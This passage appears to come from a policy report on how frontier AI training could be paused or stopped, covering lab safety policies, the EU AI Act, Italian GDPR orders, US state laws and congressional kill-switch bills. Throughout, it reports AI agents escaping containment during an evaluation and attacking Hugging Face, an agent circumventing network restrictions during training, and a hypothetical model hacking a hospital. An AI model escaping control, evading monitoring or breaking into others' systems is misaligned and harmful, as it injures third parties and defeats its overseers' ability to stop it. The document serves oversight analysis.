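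The argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful labs take the lead and the world may be no safer. The argument is serious, but accepting it greatly weakens the rule, because a stop can last no longer than the lab's lead. For a US lab that is a few months at most, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. In mid-November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. If the lead is measured by public models, Anthropic had none and its policy did not require the delay, though it may still have been ahead with unreleased models.

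OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. In the April 2025 version, the threshold most relevant to AGI is the Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI achieve a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

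OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. This is a weaker limit than it first appears, because OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards before it can resume. Its work on Astra, for example, continued once its systems met the new security requirements. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both allow themselves exceptions if a competitor is less careful.

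According to Mathur, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had raised the standards it required before training its next generation of models. Its managers then gave themselves longer to meet those standards. As reported, neither Amodei's essay nor the prospectus attributes the November delay to a capability threshold. The delay fits the definition of a precautionary pause, though Amodei had also written in September that every lab should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

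### Why stopping alone is hard

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because he estimated that the leading US labs are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese labs seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A lab with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by pausing for six weeks.

Anthropic's rivals did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on one index of coding agents, by Google's account. Coding matters a great deal to Anthropic's business, and customers who switch to a better coding model in December may not return in the spring.

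Anthropic also needs new models that people will pay for, because it has committed to large computing bills. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that it has agreed to pay $475 billion for computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, and that two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. He found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so it could easily afford a six-week delay. A year's delay would be riskier, because investors would start to doubt that the revenue needed to cover those contracts would ever arrive.

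By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that any pacing beyond outside evaluators would have to cover the whole industry, though the 14-day rule goes slightly further than that.

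The delay may put off dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled the effect of such measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median of only two to three days for the pretraining delay, and adds that the true figure is probably a little higher. The effect is small because researchers continue to improve their methods while the run is on hold.

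On the same model, the 14-day rule would matter more than the late start. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide distributions, and nobody has been able to test the model against a real case of AI building AI. But it is plausible that a waiting period would matter more, because it applies to every new AI model, while a late start happens only once.

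Amodei's description, "very substantial", and Lifland's figure of two to three days can both be right, because six weeks without a new model may lose Anthropic customers while hardly changing the date at which AI becomes dangerous. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that labs will volunteer for such delays, since the lab bears most of the loss and the public gains only a few days.

### Two open letters

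If stopping alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is for all of them to stop together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major lab paused. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched a rival lab within months.

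Amodei still thinks the letter made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what researchers would have done with the extra months, given that the models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment, he says, would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He argues that current models give researchers plenty to study, so an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. His point about research is reasonable, but the letter also asked for time to build regulators and auditing, and by the summer of 2026 the labs would have benefited from three more years of both.

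The 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* came from employees of the competing labs. Axios wrote on September 1 that the frontier companies had joined forces to sign it. That overstates what the signatures can do, because employees cannot commit their employers' training budgets. They can show their managers that people at rival labs share their worries, which makes it less likely that a lab that slows down will do so alone. They can also put pressure on a lab by leaving, because labs compete hard for the same few thousand people.

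The word "pacing" made the letter easier to sign than the 2023 letter. Amodei defines it as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and says it does not mean halting training. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China insisted on racing.

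US antitrust law makes it legally risky for labs to slow down together, even if they want to. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to postpone new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered the September essay by telling labs to police themselves without forming a cartel. OpenAI had argued in a June report that democratic governments should set the rules, a day before Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Each company could therefore support a slowdown in principle while waiting for someone else to make it possible.

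### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, argues against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when the run begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, the products that earn money this quarter came out on time, with Claude Opus 5.5 released ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

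A more cynical version, popular on social media, is that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the failure as restraint. The prospectus makes this unlikely to be the full explanation, and because of it even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The run might have slipped by a few weeks anyway, as large training runs often do.

Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of how investors judged the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but investors had known about the delay since October, and index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

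In Anthropic's defence, it has made larger sacrifices before. It held back its Mythos models from February to June 2026, which Amodei later said had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Amodei also does not ask the public to rely on the company's word. In his September essay, he admitted that however long Anthropic's risk reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles this out as his most important concession.

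Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who would have ongoing access roughly equal to that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside large banks in a similar way. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic committed to it in September without waiting for other labs, and OpenAI soon followed.

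An evaluator with that access could quickly settle most of the dispute about the delay by comparing the start date in Anthropic's internal plans with the actual start date in its computing cluster records. Compliance with the 14-day rule would be harder to check. Someone would have to log every job that used the new model and decide whether each one was safety work, and the same experiment can often serve both safety and other purposes. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not mention any such log.

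So far the evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz says the labs are doing useful things by letting evaluators in, but are withholding full employee-like access because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Anthropic heavily redacted the public version of METR's investigation at the company. The investigation ended on October 29, before the training run's original start date in November, so METR could not have seen whether the run began then. A later evaluator could confirm that Anthropic waited until January, but Anthropic would still decide whether it had waited long enough, because Amodei set no measurable standard for starting the run.

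## Laws already in force in Europe and US states

No official had to approve OpenAI's return to training in October 2026, and none has to approve the start of Anthropic's delayed run. Laws in Europe and some US states require frontier labs to report serious incidents, and in Europe officials can also take a model off the market. It is much less clear that any of these laws lets an official stop a model's training.

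### How the EU can remove a model from its market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model is that capable once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before training ends. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

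The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, would normally first request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules for these evaluations let the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

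Article 93, as published on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU. That condition does not apply to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can hold talks with the developer before making a request. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, and most cases would probably end that way.

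A developer cannot safely ignore such a request. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach, including refusing an Article 93 request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with Anthropic's cash reserves could pay that and carry on, since 3% is $300 million for every $10 billion of turnover. The greater threat is the loss of customers, because few European businesses would want to build on a model that the Commission had told its developer to withdraw.

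### The Commission's first four months

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed the Commission on their incidents, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By August 26 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten of the companies received questions about safety and about twenty about copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*.

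In September a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent the two companies formal requests after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient.

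The Commission then asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says its panel of independent experts contributed to the questions. Virkkunen said the Commission sent a set of questions on the incidents on November 6. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

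Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI's September pause began and ended before the Commission sent its questions about the incidents, though four months is not slow for a new regulator. The AI Office has few people for the job. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission may be able to move faster in urgent cases, since its draft procedural rules provided for interim measures, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU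 AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The Commission has not announced any such measures against a frontier lab.

### Does the AI Act cover training?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer puts it on the market, so several lawyers think the summer's incidents fall outside it. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exception does little to help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a trial meant to gather data, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

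A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to find in the Act. The duties depend on a developer putting a model on the market, and a developer has not done that just because its model broke into a company's servers.

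The Commission has a better case where the model involved was already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the Hugging Face attack, and selected customers had been using it since June. If any of them were in the EU, OpenAI could not easily argue that Sol was still a pre-market research project. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

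It is less clear whether EU law covers the internal model behind most of the attack. Under the European Commission's guidance, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to providing a service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A lab that uses an unreleased model to run its customer service would probably be covered, but one that uses it only for research could argue that it is not. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision and is not bound by the guidance.

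The EU AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, so the Commission can ask an American lab how it trained that model in Texas. The Act can also make access to the European market depend on how the developer trained the model. For example, developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law even if they do all their training elsewhere.

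Article 93 would be harder to use to stop a training run, because "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall" all concern a model's availability. The Commission could try to argue that a pause is a measure to reduce risk, which the article also allows it to request, but it would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern. The lab would cite the research exemption, and its defence would be even stronger if it had no plan to offer the model in Europe. The Commission could more plausibly punish a lab for careless training after the lab had started selling the model.

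OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted a somewhat wider duty by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise covers training, but the lab itself judges the risks, as it does under its own policy.

### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT in Italy before the AI Act existed. On March 30, 2023, ten days after a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets authorities limit or ban the use of personal data. The Garante said that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data,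 had no apparent legal basis for collecting it to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. In April the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after about four weeks. By then it had expanded its privacy notices, given Europeans a form to object to training on their data, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal.

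The order covered training data as well as the chatbot, and a strict reading might have required OpenAI to stop training on Italians' data until it had a legal basis. But OpenAI cut off its users in Italy and kept working. This was far easier for OpenAI than obeying the US export order of June 2026 was for Anthropic, because OpenAI could block a country without knowing its users' nationality.

The block on DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, lasted much longer. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind its chatbot what personal data they collected, whether they used it for training and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian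 stores. The Garante does not seem to have lifted the order.

The Garante used much the same power against both companies, so its orders probably differed in length because the companies responded differently. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and negotiated, while DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. The order against DeepSeek didn't stop people in Italy from downloading its published weights and running the model on their own hardware, or stop the lab from training in China.

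Italy acted within days in both cases because the GDPR did not require it to evaluate a model first. It would find it harder to do this to OpenAI again, because OpenAI based its European business in Ireland in February 2024 and the Irish regulator now leads on most GDPR cases about the company. Other national authorities can normally act alone only in urgent cases, and for up to three months.

### Reporting laws in three US states

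California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The law covers developers once they start training a model they intend to take past the threshold, even if they never release it.

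Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, and loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, the most likely remaining ground is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's duty to report it to California would have depended on that ground.

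Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own published framework. This gives some legal force to policies like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company that promised to halt development at a certain threshold and did not could face a penalty, though a trivial one for a company of OpenAI's size. The company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not let any official order a halt. The attorney general might seek one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit unlawful business practices, but a judge would be reluctant to stop a training run over a late report.

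New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and in its final form largely follows SB 53. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and report safety incidents to it within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, which was the part of the law most likely to keep a finished model from release.

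Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to this kind of scheme. An audit could reveal violations of a lab's own safety framework that the lab might otherwise leave out of its reports. Such a finding could give officials evidence for a lawsuit, but it would not stop a training run by itself. All three laws would lose much of their force if Congress overrode them, as some federal bills propose.

California came closer to regulating training directly with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a full shutdown, which included stopping the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under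 which it would carry out a shutdown.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, but it would not have let any official order a shutdown directly. Its shutdown requirement would have been useful in September 2026, when OpenAI was slow to stop a run after an alert. The attorney general could have argued that OpenAI had not shut the run down promptly, without having to show that anyone had been harmed.

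Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection has some merit, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same computing threshold. The 2026 Hugging Face attack weakened the second objection, because the model behind most of the attack was not deployed in any setting.

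### What the attorneys general secured from OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have additional power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and each state's attorney general supervises charities. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business in 2025, it needed both attorneys general to agree not to object. They did so that October, after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions.

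The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. The committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model's release even if the company's own rules would allow it.

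The committee is a stronger check than a policy that managers apply to themselves, because its members do not run the company. But it is still inside OpenAI, and the agreement mentions release, not training. The committee could perhaps require a pause in training as a measure to reduce risk, and the company's directors would find it awkward to refuse a committee of their controlling shareholder. The attorneys general cannot make the committee act. They could go to court if OpenAI broke its commitments or the foundation neglected its charitable purpose, but a judge would probably give the committee's members considerable latitude in judging risk.

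No public evidence shows that the committee used its power in 2026. OpenAI briefed the committee on the new controls before restarting its largest RL run in August, and has not said that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the committee. The committee may have influenced both decisions in private. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters in November that several US states were investigating the incidents.

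### A serious incident during training

Suppose a large San Francisco lab is using more than 10^26 operations to train a new model in Texas in February 2027. The lab has signed the EU's code of practice and sells older models in Europe. During RL training, the new model reaches the internet, breaks into a German hospital's network and disables some equipment, and a patient is injured.

The lab has lost control of a model and someone has been hurt, so it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the equipment is still failing and patients are in danger, the lab has 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond. New York's deadline is 72 hours, though the lab might argue that the state's law does not cover a model that nobody has developed or used in New York.

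Signatories to the EU's code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, or two days if the breach has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The lab could claim that the research exemption relieves it of any duty to report, but relying on that would be unwise with a patient in hospital and the Commission already investigating similar cases. If the model took patients' records, the hospital would also have to notify its data protection authority, normally within 72 hours.

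None of the officials who receive these reports could clearly order the lab to stop the run. California's emergency office has no such power, and the attorney general could seek a penalty only if the lab reported late or broke its own framework. New York's office would be in much the same position. The Commission could demand documents and perhaps an evaluation, but it could not recall a model the lab had never released. If the Commission had good evidence that the lab's older models shared the fault, it could ask the lab to withdraw them from Europe. The German data protection authority could order the lab to stop using any patient data it had obtained.

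The hospital could ask an American court for an injunction but, like Hugging Face, would be more likely to get an order for better containment than a halt to training. If the lab were OpenAI, its Safety and Security Committee could block the model's release. Otherwise, the lab's managers could restart the run once they were satisfied with their own repairs. If the model had instead broken into the hospital's billing system and injured nobody, the lab might not have had to report it to California.

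## Bills in Congress that would let officials stop a model

No federal law clearly lets an official stop a training run because the model is dangerous. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of the House introduced two bills that would give officials emergency powers over frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security have a model shut down after a serious incident. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's training, internal use or release before it does any harm. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,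 and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Neither bill had become law by early December.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | Companies that sell access to AI systems built with over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Any company that has begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as loss of control, outside structured testing | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage |
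| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary |
| What can stop | Running the model and access to it; training is not listed | Training, internal use and release |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation; ten years in prison for wilful violations |
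| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | A hearing at Commerce; a federal court in Washington once the order is final |

### A kill switch with an exemption for tests

The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an emergency order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and Homeland Security would check that it had obeyed. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argued that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. The point is fair, since OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a run by hand in September.

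The bill would be much less useful for stopping training. The Secretary could argue that an order to "shut down" a model also covers its training, and that the listed actions are only examples. But a lab would point to the bill's term for its scheme, "deployment-corrections framework", and reply that Congress meant models already in use. California's vetoed SB 1047 expressly included training in its definition of a shutdown.

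It is doubtful that the bill would have applied to the July attack. A loss of control counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents attacked Hugging Face during the ExploitGym evaluation. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's systems. The bill supports that reading by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing". The department's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, since developers need to provoke bad behaviour safely and an attack on another company's servers is not safe. Congress could settle the matter by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

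OpenAI could also argue, less convincingly, that the bill covers only systems it sells, and that it never sold the research model behind most of the attack. But OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year from other models, and the definition of an incident does not require the company to have offered the model involved to customers. If each model had to qualify separately, the revenue test would exempt every new one, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in June 2026, could not have qualified until 2027. A court would probably avoid reading the bill that way.

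Lieu's published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the exemption can't have been a response to the attack. The sponsors still used the attack to promote the bill. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that they also cited Commerce's June 12 action against Anthropic. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

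The bill arguably fits the September 20 incident better, though that incident was much less harmful. The agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions during a training run, which is not obviously a structured test. But OpenAI had already stopped the run, and it is unclear whether an order under the bill could have kept it stopped.

### Suspending training in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act deals directly with training. The Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too close. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45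 days unless the Secretary made a full written finding and replaced it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order would have to state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once they were met. The June order against Anthropic included no such criteria. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

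If a company disobeyed, a court would have to issue an injunction without requiring proof of irreparable harm. That would remove one of the main obstacles in an ordinary lawsuit against a lab.

The bill would also take power away from the government by making this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer use the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers for that purpose. But the bill might not have prevented the June order, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified it by citing the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could do the same, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

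The emergency power has no exemption for testing and covers models that a lab never intends to release, so the bill could have applied in July. OpenAI has not published the research model's training compute, but the model was about as large as Sol and very probably passed the threshold. The level of risk would have been harder to establish, because the agents took a limited amount of private data, which is far less harm than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Commerce could have argued that the next attack might be far worse. In Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Trahan said that the breach could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. OpenAI would have replied that it had already deactivated the model and restricted its other agents.

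OpenAI's reply would probably defeat a final order but not a provisional one, because a court could review a provisional order only on a constitutional claim until a final order replaced it. Lutnick could therefore have stopped OpenAI's frontier RL training for up to six weeks on fairly thin evidence, whereas OpenAI chose to stop part of it for two weeks.

The bill's reporting rule might have mattered more. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but if the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May counted, Commerce would have known of the problem about six weeks before the attack.

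The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months and examine internal use as well as products. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. METR and Redwood had no comparable duty when they reviewed OpenAI in 2026.

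### A test before release and a ban on superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would bar developers from releasing these models unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for releasing one anyway. The department would also have to prepare options for Congress, which could include nationalisation, in case superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seemed likely to arise.

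The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not have stopped the July attack, because its ban applies to release and OpenAI had not released the research model. The Energy Department might have demanded information about the model, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop training it.

Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar describes the target of the bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, as AI "too powerful for humans to control". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not superintelligent in any usual sense, but for several days nobody at OpenAI controlled them. A ban based on superintelligence would probably not have covered them. One based on control might have, but it would then also cover fairly ordinary models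 with bad safeguards. To enforce a ban, an official would need a way to distinguish those models from ones too powerful to control before training finished, and no accepted test exists.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law that would go further than either House bill without banning anything. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out all five:

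- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before they begin training it and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every lab would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to do.
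- A lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given capability level without safety and security to match.

In June, Amodei asked for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the aviation regulator does with aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The November proposal extends that power to training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this close to a licence to train. This slightly overstates it, because a lab could begin training unless the agency objected, but he is right that the agency could act before a danger was imminent, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not allow.

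Parekh also reports that Amodei had considered a limit on the computing power used for capabilities research. Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer. Thresholds would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can count chips but has to test a model to find out what it can do, and some abilities appear only after months of use.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is reasonable, because the wait would matter most when AI research was moving fastest. If a lab had to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, it could produce only about four generations a year, however quickly it could train them. A 60-day wait would allow about six. In practice the limit would be looser, since researchers could keep using the previous model. A lab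 could also try to divide one large improvement into several small ones, none big enough to trigger the wait, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined a much more capable model.

Under these principles, an agency could have intervened before the July attack. OpenAI would have had to assess its research models before training them, and an evaluator inside the company might have seen the agents' message board in May. The waiting period would have made no difference, because OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability rather than using it to build another model.

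### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

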